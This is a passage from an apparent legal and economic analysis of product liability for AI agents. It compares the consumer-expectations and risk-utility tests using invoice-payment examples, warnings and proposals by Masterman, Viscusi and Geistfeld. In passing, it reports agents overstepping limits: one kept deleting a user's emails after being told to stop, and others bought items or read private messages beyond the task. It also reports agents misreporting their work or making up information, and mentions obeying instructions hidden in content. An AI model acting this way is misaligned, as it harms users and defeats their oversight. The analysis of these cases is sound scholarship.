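Twenty students are a small sample, but other research has found similar expectations. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared about whether they could undo an action and whether it matched what they had wanted. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 81 per cent of 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate steps, and doing so cut task time by about 14 per cent. A lawyer could cite such results to show that users expect an agent to ask before it does something irreversible.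 Such evidence is hardly necessary when the user has told the agent to ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an AI safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

Yan's own experiment tested what people do when an agent asks for permission. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The 35 people in the third group set rules before the day began,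 choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

These 35 people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the agent asked them about an action beyond the task, they approved it two-thirds of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the people who had to decide on every action. In 56 cases, the agent asked to do something the rule-writers had said before the experiment it should never do, and they allowed it in 24. People in all three groups reported feeling in control. No real money or messages were at risk, which may have made participants careless, and Yan couldn't tell why the rule-writers approved more.

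Results like these could help a developer in court. If a user complained that the agent had sent an email without asking, the developer could reply that she would probably have said yes. This would be an argument about causation, not about whether the design met her expectations. A plaintiff must also prove that the defect caused her loss, and the agent's failure to ask didn't cause it if she would have approved the email anyway.

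People may also misjudge how closely they will watch an AI system. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people used AI 47 per cent of the time, against a predicted 33 per cent. On easier versions of the tasks, they used it 38 per cent of the time, against a predicted 20 per cent, and there was no evidence that it saved them time or effort. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they may have learned when to step in. Even so, a juror who thinks any sensible user reads each request before approving it may be describing what people intend to do more than what they do.

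### Names, manners and advertisements

A developer can change what people expect without changing the product. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to ChatGPT or to a person, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while ChatGPT solved 66 per cent of each, so ChatGPT was the better choice only for the hard ones. About half the participants saw a named AI that typed out its answers as a person would, and the rest saw a "black box" with no human features.

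At the end, 34 per cent of those who had seen the human-like version chose to give the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15 per cent of those who had seen the black-box version. The share who made the best choice was 55 per cent with the human-like version and 73 per cent with the black box. The system performed equally well in both versions, but the human features still affected people's judgment after 60 decisions. A plain presentation could therefore count as a safety measure, though a company that wants people to like its agent has a reason to avoid it.

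Studies have found that the name "Autopilot", which Tesla uses for a driver-assistance system, leads some drivers to misunderstand what the car can do. California has restricted the use of terms such as "Full Self-Driving". In *Predicting the Inevitable*, Reed (2024) describes advertisements for automated vehicles in which the driver sings along to music while tapping both hands on the seat and on one leg. Reed also describes a television test in which a Honda with self-driving functions went straight off the end of a road at full speed. Honda answered that the system isn't meant to detect where a road ends and that the driver must stay in control. Someone who had learned about such cars from the advertisements might not have known that.

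Advertising of this kind can raise the legal standard as well as the public's hopes. Reed notes that the Third Restatement lets courts consider expectations that arise from "product portrayal and marketing" when they weigh risks against benefits. Under the expectations test, advertising may be among a plaintiff's best evidence. Its value depends on how fully it describes the product's behaviour. A Honda manual that described when the airbag would inflate helped Lucille McCabe in California, but Ford's description of its trucks as "rugged" didn't help an Oregon driver whose wheel broke. "Autopilot" seems to fall between these, because it suggests that the driver can attend to something else but doesn't describe what the car will do in any particular situation. An advertisement that shows a driver attending to something else comes close to an instruction to do so.

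An AI agent can also raise its user's expectations by what it says. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes a Canadian tribunal's decision that an airline was liable for information its chatbot had made up, because customers had reasonably taken it to be true. That dispute was about a company's statements to its customers, not a defective product. But if an agent reports that it has verified an invoice when it has only read it, a court that accepted a printed manual as evidence of what users expect would have little reason to ignore the agent's message, which reached the user as she was deciding whether to check. Developers might do well to worry about this, given how overconfident the agents in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments were.

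### What everyone knows about AI

People can hardly complain that a danger was unexpected when everyone knows of it. The Tennessee worker who injured his hand in a metal press lost his case on that reasoning, and R.J. Reynolds relied on it in the Connecticut cigarette case. Almost everyone has now heard that AI makes mistakes, so a developer might argue that no mistake by an agent can be unexpected.

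This argument is too broad, because users would have to know about the particular kind of failure before it could count as obvious. Everyone knows that cars crash, but the California Supreme Court still thought that drivers expect a car not to explode at a stoplight. The experiments on mathematics problems and parenting advice suggest that users often won't know how an AI can fail, because they look for its mistakes where a person would make them. Someone who expects an agent to make mistakes on a complicated tax form may not know that it could obey an instruction hidden in a recipe.

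Common knowledge also changes over time, and so does any standard based on it. If people distrust agents at first, the expectations test will be easy for the earliest agents to pass and will get harder as people come to trust them. The same agent could pass the test one year and fail it five years later without having become any more dangerous. One could defend this by arguing that wary users take more care and so need less protection. But it seems backwards as a guide for developers, because the test would be easiest to pass when agents were new and developers knew least about how they fail.

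Expectations may not develop so neatly, or become accurate. Reed thinks the test doesn't suit automated vehicles yet but might once they are common and consumers know more about them. That depends on people learning from experience. The coding agent's experienced users may have done so, since they can quickly see whether the agent has succeeded. But in He and colleagues' experiment, subjects who had used AI more were no better at predicting its choices. Someone whose agent has paid two hundred genuine invoices may trust it more as a result, without ever having seen what it does with a forged one.

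### Could a developer write its own standard?

The expectations test appears to let developers lower the legal standard for their agents by posting a notice, which costs almost nothing. A developer that didn't want to make its agent safer could announce that the agent was unsafe. If users believed the announcement, they would expect less, and the law would then require less. A disclaimer could lower expectations at once, whereas the shoddy industry that worried Justice McDonald in the cigarette case had to wait for its customers to expect less.

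A developer that calls its own agent unsafe will lose sales only if people act on the notice. Virk and Liu, cited by Pochampally and colleagues, found that people who don't program often missed critical flaws in an AI system's analyses even after an explicit warning that it makes mistakes. A notice that users ignore may still help the developer in court, without reducing its sales.

How much a warning helps depends partly on which Restatement a court follows. Under a comment to section 402A of the Second Restatement, a seller may assume that people will read and obey a warning, and a product that is safe for those who do isn't defective. Under the comments to the Third Restatement, warnings are one factor in judging a design, but a warning can't substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. This is partly because users may be inattentive, which is consistent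 with what Virk and Liu found.

Even under the older rule, a notice that "AI can make mistakes" is a weak defence for an agent. People can obey a saw's warning to keep their fingers away from the blade and still cut wood. But to obey the AI notice, the user of a bill-paying agent would have to check every payment, which is the work she had handed over. A developer that advertises freedom from paperwork can hardly claim that it expected customers to do this checking.

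Goodwin's reasoning about the "rugged" truck also implies that a general notice that an agent can make mistakes shouldn't lower users' expectations about any particular request, because it doesn't tell them which requests the agent will get wrong. If plaintiffs use this reasoning to argue that a manual's promise to ask before deleting files is evidence of what users expect, even those who never read it, they would have to accept that a plain statement in the manual that the agent deletes files without asking is evidence too.

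The danger that developers will write their own standard is therefore greatest where a warning is specific and the expectations test is the only one available. Clune counts seven states that use only that test. In California and Connecticut, a user who had received a warning could still challenge the product's balance of risks and benefits. Under the recitals to the new European directive, a manufacturer can't escape liability just by listing side effects.

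Unlike a general notice about mistakes, a specific warning would bring users' expectations closer to the truth. Suppose a developer tells users that its agent can't recognise a change in a supplier's bank details, and shows them this message whenever such a change occurs. Users then know which payments to check and can leave the others alone. The law professor Mark Geistfeld has proposed another kind of specific warning, for driverless cars, which would state the risk as a number.

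But a specific warning can become evidence against the developer. A message that appears whenever bank details change shows that the developer knew of the weakness and that its software could detect the change. The plaintiff's lawyer in a risk-utility case would then ask why the agent didn't hold the payment until the user replied.

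## How safe a product does each test lead developers to make?

A developer that cares only about profit will make its agent hold a suspicious payment if the hold costs less than the damages it avoids. Courts award damages in different circumstances under the consumer expectations test and the risk-utility test, so the two tests can lead the same developer to build different agents. Masterman and Viscusi compare the tests in a simple economic model.

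The model starts with a buyer who already faces some risk, such as the risk of a car crash. Call this baseline risk p₀ and the loss from a crash d. A product costs c and gives her a benefit b, apart from any effect on safety, and she expects her risk to be pₑ once she owns it. If she cares only about average gains and losses, she buys the product when

b > c + (pₑ − p₀)d

Masterman and Viscusi give the example of a $1,000 warning system that lowers a driver's annual chance of crashing from 10 to 7 per cent. The system has no other benefit, so over a single year it is worth buying only if a crash would cost the driver more than about $33,000.

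The true risk, p, doesn't appear in this formula, because a buyer can act only on what she believes. It does matter for liability. Under the expectations test, the maker is liable when the true risk exceeds the expected one:

p > pₑ

Under the risk-utility test, the maker is liable when a safer alternative, marked here with a small a, would leave the buyer at least as well off:

bₐ − cₐ − pₐd ≥ b − c − pd

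Each side is a product's benefit minus its price and the average harm it does. Courts don't do this calculation, and Masterman and Viscusi say only that the risk-utility test is an attempt to approximate it.

### Meeting expectations or paying for the accidents

A product is efficiently safe when its maker has taken every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no others. In the model, the risk-utility test always leads makers to this level. A maker that leaves out a worthwhile precaution has to pay for the accidents, and one that goes further spends money without reducing its liability.

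Under the expectations test, the maker's best choice depends on what buyers expect. If they expect little, the maker has no reason to exceed their expectations, since it owes no damages and they won't pay extra for safety they can't see. If they expect somewhat more than efficient safety, the maker meets that expectation, because falling even slightly short would make it liable for every accident. But if they expect something close to perfection, the maker saves money by providing only efficient safety and paying the damages. Raising expectations therefore makes the product safer only up to a point, beyond which it becomes less safe.

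### A thousand payments

Suppose that in the invoice example, a human clerk sends three of every 1,000 payments to the wrong account and an AI agent sends two. Users expect the agent to send only one. Each wrong payment costs the user $2,000. If the agent asked for confirmation before unusual payments, it would average 0.5 errors per 1,000 payments, saving users 1.5 × $2,000 = $3,000 per 1,000 payments.

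If this confirmation step costs $1,200, including the users' time, an agent without it fails both tests. The agent makes more errors than users expect, and the step would have saved more than it cost. The developer adds the step because it would otherwise owe $4,000 for the two errors under either test.

The agent fails the test even though it makes fewer errors than the clerk. Herbosch (2025) defends this sort of result in *Liability for AI Agents*, arguing that developers whose agents outperform people still need a reason to make them as reliable as they reasonably can. A standard set at the clerk's three errors would give the developer no reason to spend $1,200 to save its users $3,000.

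If the step costs $5,000, an agent without it passes the risk-utility test but fails the expectations test. The developer leaves the step out under either test, since even paying $4,000 in damages is cheaper than spending $5,000 on the step. The agent is therefore the same under both tests, but the developer bears the loss only under the expectations test.

Now suppose users expect four errors and the step costs $1,200. An agent without the step passes the expectations test but fails the risk-utility test, so only the risk-utility test leads the developer to add the step. Under the expectations test, the developer could even switch to a cheaper model that made four errors and still owe nothing.

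| Errors users expect | Cost of the step | What the developer does under consumer expectations | What it does under risk-utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | Adds the step | Adds the step |
| 1 | $3,500 | Adds the step | Leaves it out and owes nothing |
| 1 | $5,000 | Leaves it out and pays $4,000 | Leaves it out and owes nothing |
| 4 | $1,200 | Leaves it out and owes nothing | Adds the step |

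In the row where the step costs $3,500, the expectations test makes the developer too careful. The step costs $500 more than it saves, but the developer adds it to avoid $4,000 in damages. Once the agent meets expectations, the developer owes nothing for the remaining errors, which still cost users $1,000. If the developer had to pay for every error, whatever users expected, it would spend $4,500 with the step and $4,000 without it, so it would leave the step out. The expectations test can therefore lead to a safer agent than a rule under which the developer always pays.

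### Buying the wrong agent

On these numbers, the risk-utility test looks better because it leads the developer to add the step exactly when it is worth its cost. But even an agent that is as safe as it should be can be a bad purchase for someone who thinks it is safer.

A firm might have an unusually careful clerk who makes only half an error per 1,000 payments. Replacing the clerk with the agent would save the firm $2,500 in wages, net of the agent's price. The firm expects the agent to make one error, which would cost $1,000 more than the clerk's errors, so it buys the agent expecting to gain $1,500. The agent actually makes two errors, which cost $3,000 more than the clerk's, and the firm loses $500. If the confirmation step would have cost $5,000, the agent passes the risk-utility test, and the firm has no claim.

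Under the expectations test, the developer would owe $4,000 for every 1,000 payments and would have to raise its price by that much to recover the money. The firm would lose nothing to the agent's errors, but at the higher price it would be $500 worse off than with its clerk, so it would keep the clerk. A firm with an ordinary clerk, who makes three errors, would still gain $4,500 by switching. The higher price would prevent the mistaken purchase even if neither firm learned how many errors the agent makes.

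Masterman and Viscusi's main argument for a test based on expectations is that it reduces mistaken purchases. They claim that the risk-utility test maximises such purchases, because under it a maker ignores what buyers believe. This is an exaggeration, since a maker that faced no liability could sell something much more dangerous. They are right, though, that the risk-utility test does not help buyers who misjudge an efficiently safe product.

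The expectations test also doesn't help buyers who underestimate an agent. If people expect four errors and the agent makes two, some who would benefit from it won't buy it. Under the test, the developer may correct their mistake by making the agent worse until it makes four errors. Buyers' expectations are then accurate, but nobody is better off except perhaps the developer.

In theory, a court applying the risk-utility test could compare the agent with having no agent, and find it defective if buyers would be better off without it. That would not help the firm with the careful clerk, because most firms benefit from the agent. Masterman and Viscusi also dislike having judges decide which products are worth having, since people differ in how much risk they will accept for a given benefit.

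In their view, the choice of test depends on whether people lose more from extra accidents or from mistaken purchases. They suspect people would give up a little safety to avoid products that endanger them in unexpected ways, and they based a narrower expectations test on that idea.

### When the developer has to guess

In the model, the maker knows exactly what buyers expect. In practice, a developer may have to guess what a jury will say buyers expected. Suppose a jury could find that they expected either one error or four. If the confirmation step costs $1,200, the developer adds it only if it thinks the jury is more than 30 per cent likely to say one, because 30 per cent of $4,000 is $1,200. If the step costs $3,500, the likelihood has to be above 87.5 per cent. Masterman and Viscusi conclude that makers will tend to gamble on the lower standard, and that whether a maker has to pay will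 depend partly on who sits on the jury.

Complexity makes the guess harder. A car has about 30,000 parts, and Masterman and Viscusi point out that buyers don't have a belief about the risk of each one. Buyers have a rough belief about the whole car, and a jury must work out from that what they expected of the part that broke. Since a maker can't tell which part a lawsuit will be about, it has less reason to improve any particular one. A user's belief about an agent is probably just as general. She may think it is "pretty reliable", and a jury would have to work out from that how many forged invoices she expected it to accept.

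The model also assumes that everyone who loses money collects damages and nobody has legal fees. An expert would often cost more than a user who has lost $2,000 could recover. If users recovered only a quarter of their losses, the developer would expect to pay $1,000 instead of $4,000, and it would leave out the $1,200 step under either test. Group lawsuits could restore some of the incentive to include it.

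The user's loss may not count at all, because it is purely financial. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that negligence law should cover some financial and emotional injuries caused by foundation models, the general-purpose models on which agents run, when a model acts much like a person who commits a serious wrong. The proposal might cover an agent that emptied its user's account, but probably not one fooled by a forger, because a clerk who made the same mistake would not have committed a serious wrong.

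### What a court cannot see

A confirmation step is easy to demonstrate in court, but many other choices that determine an agent's safety are harder to demonstrate. Suppose the developer could have cut the agent's errors from two to one by spending $1,000 to train it on more examples of forged invoices. The training would have saved users $2,000, so the risk-utility test ought to require it. But a plaintiff would have to show that the extra training would have produced a better agent, and the developer may be the only one able to find out. If the court can't tell, the developer can skip the training and still pass the test. The developer may even avoid checking whether the training works, because a positive result would be evidence against it.

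The expectations test does better when courts can't identify the precautions a developer could have taken. If users expect one error, a court only needs to know that the agent makes two, not why. The developer can avoid $4,000 in damages by spending $1,000 on training that no court will examine. The risk-utility test can be relied on to produce efficient safety only if courts can identify such precautions. It is most reliable for visible features, such as confirmations and spending caps.

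Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which liability is strict. A plaintiff would not have to show that better data was worth its cost, but would still have to show that the data was inadequate. California's rule that the maker must justify its design addresses this burden of proof more directly, because a developer that kept no record of its training choices would have trouble defending them.

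### Losses that fall on other people

In the example so far, the person who chose the agent bears the loss. A buyer who knew the true error rate would pay up to $3,000 for the confirmation step, so developers would compete to offer it even without any threat of liability. Herbosch makes this argument about people who choose to rely on an agent, but qualifies it because a developer that can't fully predict its agent's behaviour can't fully inform them.

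Even well-informed buyers have no such reason to pay for other people's safety. When an agent pays a forger, the real supplier goes unpaid and may have to borrow to cover its own bills. If that costs the supplier $1,500 each time, the confirmation step saves $5,250 in total and is worth adding even at $5,000. But users still save only $3,000, so they won't pay $5,000 for it, and the agent's price leaves out the supplier's losses.

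This undermines the economic case for a test based on buyers' expectations. The test is meant to protect people from buying something more dangerous than they think, but the supplier hasn't bought anything. A user could know exactly how often her agent pays forgers and accept the risk because most of the cost falls on others. The agent would then meet her expectations even when it paid a forger. The risk-utility calculation can include the supplier's $1,500 if the law allows a court to count it.

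Herbosch considers a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car and a patient whose doctor misreads a scan with the help of an AI agent. They may not know that AI is involved, so leaving the loss with them won't make anyone more careful. Herbosch would therefore make developers strictly liable to such people, with a more flexible standard for the doctor or driver who chose to use the system.

Herbosch also notes that people can benefit from an agent without paying for it, as other road users do when cars crash less often. If developers pay for all the harm their systems do but earn nothing for the harm they prevent, they may sell too few systems. Reducing the damages would shift losses onto injured people, so Herbosch would consider spreading part of the cost through compulsory insurance or public subsidies.

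### Who can prevent the error most cheaply?

Economists often recommend placing a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Sharkey (2024) argues in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* that judges relied on this reasoning when they extended product liability to new risks, and that it can guide them with AI. A review of the article on the legal website Jotwell notes that the difficulty of seeing inside an AI system is less of a problem for this approach, because it aims only to reduce the cost of accidents. A court may not need to know why an agent paid a forged invoice if it can work out who could have stopped the payment cheaply.

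Users could catch the agent's mistakes by reading the invoices, but at five minutes each, reading 1,000 invoices takes about 83 hours and saves at most $4,000, or $48 an hour. The developer can train and test the agent, and it sees the agent's mistakes across all its customers at once. The developer can therefore usually prevent the mistakes at a lower cost than users can.

But developers can't foresee every action an agent will take on material they have never seen, and they can't phone a user's supplier to ask whether its bank details have changed. The most efficient precaution may need both the developer and the user. If 20 of the 1,000 payments go to unfamiliar accounts, the agent can pick them out and the user can check them in under two hours. This works only if the developer has a reason to build the alert and the user has a reason to act on it. A user who knew she would get back every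 dollar she lost might not bother to phone.

Responsibility should depend on control and knowledge. The developer should answer for the design, the testing and the updates, and the user for where she uses the agent and whether she acts on a clear alert. Courts can divide a loss by reducing damages when the user has been careless. In Herbosch's proposal, the user's share of the loss grows as the developer gives her better information. That seems right if the information is specific. But an approval button doesn't show that the user has real control, because people may approve things they had meant to forbid, as they did in Yan's experiment.

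Other companies may be better placed than either of them to prevent harm. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that the agent's provider should be responsible for actions beyond the user's authorisation, and the platform where the agent acts for poor basic security. If the forger had got into the supplier's account because an email service failed to check passwords properly, that service might have been able to prevent the fraud most cheaply.

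How the law divides a loss between companies that do business with each other may matter less. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. The supplier's spending on safety helps all the firms, but the supplier has to bargain with each one over fees and receives only part of the value it creates, so it may spend too little. Making the supplier bear some of the firms' existing liability doesn't solve this, because the supplier charges higher fees and everyone's profits and spending on safety stay the same.

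Adding liability can change how much the companies spend on safety. It gives them more to gain from preventing accidents but makes the whole business less profitable, so spending rises only if better training can prevent enough of the accidents. Tsoy considers only ordinary errors, not catastrophic risks. The result about moving liability also assumes that the supplier and the firms can bargain over safety as well as fees. A household that accepts an agent's standard terms can't do that, and neither can a supplier who has never heard of the agent, so who is liable matters a good deal to them.

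## Can the expectations test be narrowed to suit AI?

Two proposals would keep the expectations test for failures that are easy to judge. A jury may have no idea whether users expected an AI agent to pay one forged invoice in 1,000 or four in 1,000, but it may be sure they didn't expect the agent's fraud filter to make fraud more likely. Masterman and Viscusi would have courts ask only whether a product raised a risk that people expected it to lower. Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor who is drafting the American Law Institute's principles on AI liability, would have them ask whether a safeguard did worse than properly warned consumers would expect.

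### Better or worse than before

Masterman and Viscusi call their version the specific consumer expectations test. In the notation of their economic model, with baseline risk p₀, expected risk pₑ and true risk p, the maker is liable only if

pₑ < p₀ and p > p₀

An airbag that explodes when there has been no crash meets both conditions. A cigarette that causes lung cancer doesn't, because people don't smoke to protect their lungs. The test also covers benefits, so it would apply to a refrigerant that made a car's air conditioning blow hot air. When people have no specific expectation of this kind, courts would use the risk-utility test.

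In the invoice example, a human clerk sends three of every 1,000 payments to the wrong account. The table compares the ordinary expectations test with the specific one.

| Errors users expect from the agent | Errors it makes | Ordinary expectations test | Specific expectations test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Fails | Passes |
| 1 | 4 | Fails | Fails |
| 4 | 4 | Passes | Does not apply, so the court uses risk-utility |
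| 4 | 2 | Passes | Does not apply, so the court uses risk-utility |

Users who expect the agent to be perfect and users who expect one error now count the same, since both expect it to do better than the clerk. Masterman and Viscusi think that ordinary users' testimony or the product's advertising will usually settle what people expected, and that courts will easily tell whether the risk went up or down.

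That is true of an exploding airbag but not of an agent that makes four errors per thousand payments where a clerk makes three. A researcher would need to check about 55,000 payments by each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A civil court can act on weaker evidence. The developer may have the agent's records, but few firms count their clerks' mistakes.

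Damages need adjusting too. If an agent made four errors per 1,000 payments and the developer repaid every loss, the developer would owe $8,000, although the clerk's errors would have cost $6,000 anyway. Masterman and Viscusi think courts should reduce damages in such cases to reflect only the added risk. Each user here would then recover $500 of the $2,000 she lost.

### What the specific test misses

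A developer subject to the specific test has little reason to make an agent that does much better than the clerk. Masterman and Viscusi accept that a maker will take only enough care to keep the risk from rising above the baseline. Suppose again that a confirmation step would cost $1,200 and save users $3,000. An agent without the step makes two errors and passes, so the developer leaves the step out. The developer could even switch to a cheaper model that made just under three errors. The risk-utility test would require the step, but under the proposal a court uses that test only when users had no specific expectation, and these users had one, since they expected fewer errors than the clerk makes. The obvious fix is to let users bring a risk-utility claim even when the product passes the specific test.

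A safeguard that does nothing also passes the narrowed test. When Lucille McCabe's airbag failed to inflate, she was about as well protected as a driver with no airbag. A back-up agent that saved nothing would likewise leave its user's files as safe as before, unless she had deleted the originals because she trusted it.

The narrowed test would not cover a car that explodes at a stoplight, California's example of a failure any juror can judge, because people don't buy cars to reduce the risk of explosions. It might cover an agent that erases a disk when asked to rename a file, because the agent arguably destroyed what it was supposed to organise, but the lawyers would first have to agree on the agent's purpose.

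That is harder to settle for a general-purpose agent than for an airbag. Ramakrishnan calls the foundation models on which agents run "polymathic and protean", and argues that the flexibility of negligence law suits them better. Someone who uses one agent to answer email, plan holidays and pay bills mostly expects it to save time, and may never have considered whether it makes each job riskier. She would not have done some of these jobs without the agent, so they have no obvious baseline. She is more likely to have a specific expectation of a part with a name and a purpose, such as a fraud filter or a back-up tool.

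Even then, much depends on how broadly a court defines the risk. Suppose the clerk makes three wrong payments, two because of mistyped account numbers and one on a forged invoice. The agent never mistypes a number but pays two forged invoices, so wrong payments fall from three to two while payments to forgers double. Airbags raise the same problem, because they prevent injuries overall but may cause some in minor crashes like Mary Bresnahan's.

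The baseline also differs from one user to another. If a firm's careful clerk averages half an error per 1,000 payments, an agent that averages two makes four times as many errors. Masterman and Viscusi's model has a single representative consumer, so it can't show which firm's clerk a court should use as the baseline.

### Shrapnel and warning lights

Masterman and Viscusi ran an experiment to test whether people see a product that does the opposite of its job as worse than one with some other defect. They gave 128 Vanderbilt undergraduates $15 each and had them choose between a safe and a risky version of each of five car products: airbags, seatbelts, autopilot systems, air-conditioning refrigerants and gas caps. The safe version always cost $1. The risky one cost between 50 and 90 cents but had a 10, 20 or 30 per cent chance of a defect that would cost the student another $1.25 to $1.75.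 Students kept any money left over.

Each student saw one of two defects for each product, assigned at random. One defeated the product's purpose, such as an airbag that fired shrapnel at the driver or an autopilot that could not detect other cars. The other was unrelated to that purpose, such as airbag wiring that kept a warning light on or an autopilot that burned extra fuel. After each choice, the students read about a company that had sold products with the same defect. They rated its conduct and set a penalty of up to $20,000, knowing that it had already paid compensation.

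When the students were choosing for themselves and knew the odds, the kind of defect made little difference. They bought the risky version 40.1 per cent of the time when the defect defeated the product's purpose and 43.5 per cent of the time when it didn't, a gap that could easily be chance. But they penalised companies much more for defects that defeated the product's purpose, by an average of $4,420 compared with $2,711 for other defects. The gap was largest for seatbelts, at $2,827. Students were also 20 percentage points more likely to agree strongly that a defect was severe if it defeated the product's purpose.

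Masterman and Viscusi conclude that people will accept such risks if they know about them, but are outraged when a product defeats its own purpose and they weren't warned. This fits their test, which singles out the failures that anger people most. The conclusion also suggests that people will judge a product more harshly as jurors who have heard about an accident than they would have as shoppers.

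The sample was small and came from one university, and the students had no money at stake when they set the penalties. Masterman and Viscusi defend that choice by arguing that jurors have no money at stake either. A bigger problem is that most of the defects that defeated a product's purpose also injured people, while the defects unrelated to its purpose did not. The researchers kept the costs to customers the same, but students may have punished shrapnel more than a warning light simply because shrapnel is frightening. The gap in penalties was smallest, at $991, and not statistically significant for the gas cap, where neither defect could hurt anyone. But fear of injury can't be the whole explanation, because students also set significantly higher penalties for a refrigerant that blew hot air than for one that smelled bad.

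The experiment gives less support to the other half of the proposal, which leaves all other defects to the risk-utility test. About 95 per cent of the penalties were above zero, so the students wanted to punish companies for both kinds of defect. The experiment measured how severely people would punish a company, but a court must first decide whether it is liable.

### When every failure is a malfunction

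Geistfeld's proposal begins with the malfunction rule in section 3 of the Third Restatement, which lets a court infer a defect from the accident itself. Under the rule, as reprinted in *Restatement Third, Torts* (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, 1997), the accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and other causes must not be solely responsible for it. The plaintiff need not identify the defect or propose a better design. Henderson, one of the Restatement's two drafters, explains that courts use the rule most often when a product fails catastrophically and is destroyed, leaving little to examine. The owner of the car that exploded at the stoplight could rely on the rule.

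Geistfeld's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (July 2026), summarised in The ALI Adviser, argues that the Third Restatement treats a malfunction as a departure from what the maker evidently intended. The idea comes from the concept of a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from the maker's plan.

This works well enough for an airbag, which its maker intends to inflate when sensors detect certain physical conditions. If it inflates as specified and the passenger is still hurt, it hasn't malfunctioned. Geistfeld argues that AI safeguards are different because developers typically code them as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The developer then intends the safe outcome itself, so the safeguard malfunctions whenever it fails to prevent a harm. The developer is strictly liable for each of these harms, even if it was careful and the failure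 was unavoidable. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax", because a developer takes on the liability by adding the safeguard.

Suppose each of an agent's errors causes $2,000 of harm, and a fraud filter costing $1,000 per 1,000 payments would cut the errors in those payments from two to one. Suppose also that no plaintiff could prove that an agent without the filter was defective. A developer that leaves the filter out then owes nothing. If it adds the filter, and the remaining error counts as a malfunction, it spends $1,000 on the filter and $2,000 on damages. The developer is $3,000 worse off for adding the filter, even though the filter prevents $2,000 of harm for $1,000.

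The tax does less harm when a court can see that a safeguard is missing. The confirmation step costs $1,200 and still leaves half an error on average, which causes $1,000 in losses. Even if the developer had to pay for those losses, it would spend only $2,200 by adding the step. If it left the step out, it would owe $4,000 in damages under the risk-utility test. So the tax mainly discourages safeguards that the law would not have forced developers to add.

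It would also disappear if developers paid for every error, with or without a safeguard. The fraud filter would then cut the developer's total cost from $4,000 to $3,000. According to the abstract of another Geistfeld article, posted by LexBlog, many tort scholars think proving negligence or a defect will usually be infeasible when AI causes harm, and mainstream theory treats that as a reason for strict liability. Geistfeld thinks the theory is biased towards that conclusion and would instead change what counts as a malfunction.

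### A warranty without a contract

Geistfeld wants to return to section 402A of the Second Restatement, which introduced the expectations test in 1965. Lawyers widely assume that the test was meant for manufacturing defects. If so, it became redundant once the Third Restatement gave those defects their own definition. Geistfeld disputes this history, building on research by Michael Green, a law professor at Wake Forest University.

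Green (2009) argued in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements* that section 402A's drafters cared how a product performed and paid little attention to why it failed. A gun that goes off while nobody is touching the trigger is defective, whether the fault lies in its design or its manufacture. Green points out that a court can identify a manufacturing defect by comparing the product with others from the same line, so a section limited to such defects would not have needed to refer to consumers' expectations. An early draft of the section applied to food that was simply "dangerous to the consumer". The American Law Institute added the word "defective" to protect sellers of products like whiskey that are dangerous even when nothing is wrong with them.

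Green also found that the authors had not considered how much safety a designer should add to a product that already works. Courts later had to face that question in cases such as Terri Soule's, and Green thinks risk-utility is a sensible way to answer it.

Geistfeld reads this history to mean that section 402A rests on a "tort warranty", a promise of safe performance that the law attaches to a product. Unlike a warranty in contract law, it protects people who have no contract with the maker, the maker can't disclaim it, and an injured person doesn't lose her claim by failing to notify the seller. A product breaks the warranty if it malfunctions in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations. For an AI safeguard, the court would ask whether it performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. Consumers who have been warned know that a safeguard can't prevent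 every harm, so a single failure doesn't prove a malfunction.

Suppose the developer tells users that its confirmation step stops three out of four wrong payments, as it does when errors fall from two to a half. The developer would not have to pay for the remaining errors, and the perfection tax would disappear. If the step stopped only one in four, users could say that it had performed more dangerously than they had been told. The step would still pass Masterman and Viscusi's test, because it would reduce the risk a little. Geistfeld's standard therefore catches weak safeguards that theirs misses, and it could also cover an airbag that fails to inflate when the manual says it will.

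But Green's account suggests that courts may not need a new doctrine. He thinks section 3 already preserves most of what section 402A was for. Section 3's drafters at first limited it to manufacturing defects but later extended it to designs. In Green's example, a lounge chair cut off a user's finger. Even if everyone knew that the design was to blame, the user would not have to prove that a better design was available.

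The conditions in section 3 also offer a way around the perfection tax, because a court has to decide whether the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. If even the best fraud filters miss some forgeries, a missed forgery doesn't meet that condition. An agent transferring all the money in its user's account to a stranger without any invoice surely does.

### Does a trained agent have a coded goal?

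The perfection tax also depends on Geistfeld's account of how developers build safeguards, which fits some safeguards better than others. The confirmation step works much like an airbag, and it triggers when the agent is about to pay an account it has never paid before. If the agent asks for confirmation and the user approves a forged invoice, the step has worked as the developer intended.

A fraud filter may score each invoice and hold those that score above a cut-off. The developer chooses the cut-off knowing that a lower one would stop more forgeries but also delay more genuine invoices. It would be odd to say the developer intended the filter to stop every forgery, since it deliberately accepted that some would get through.

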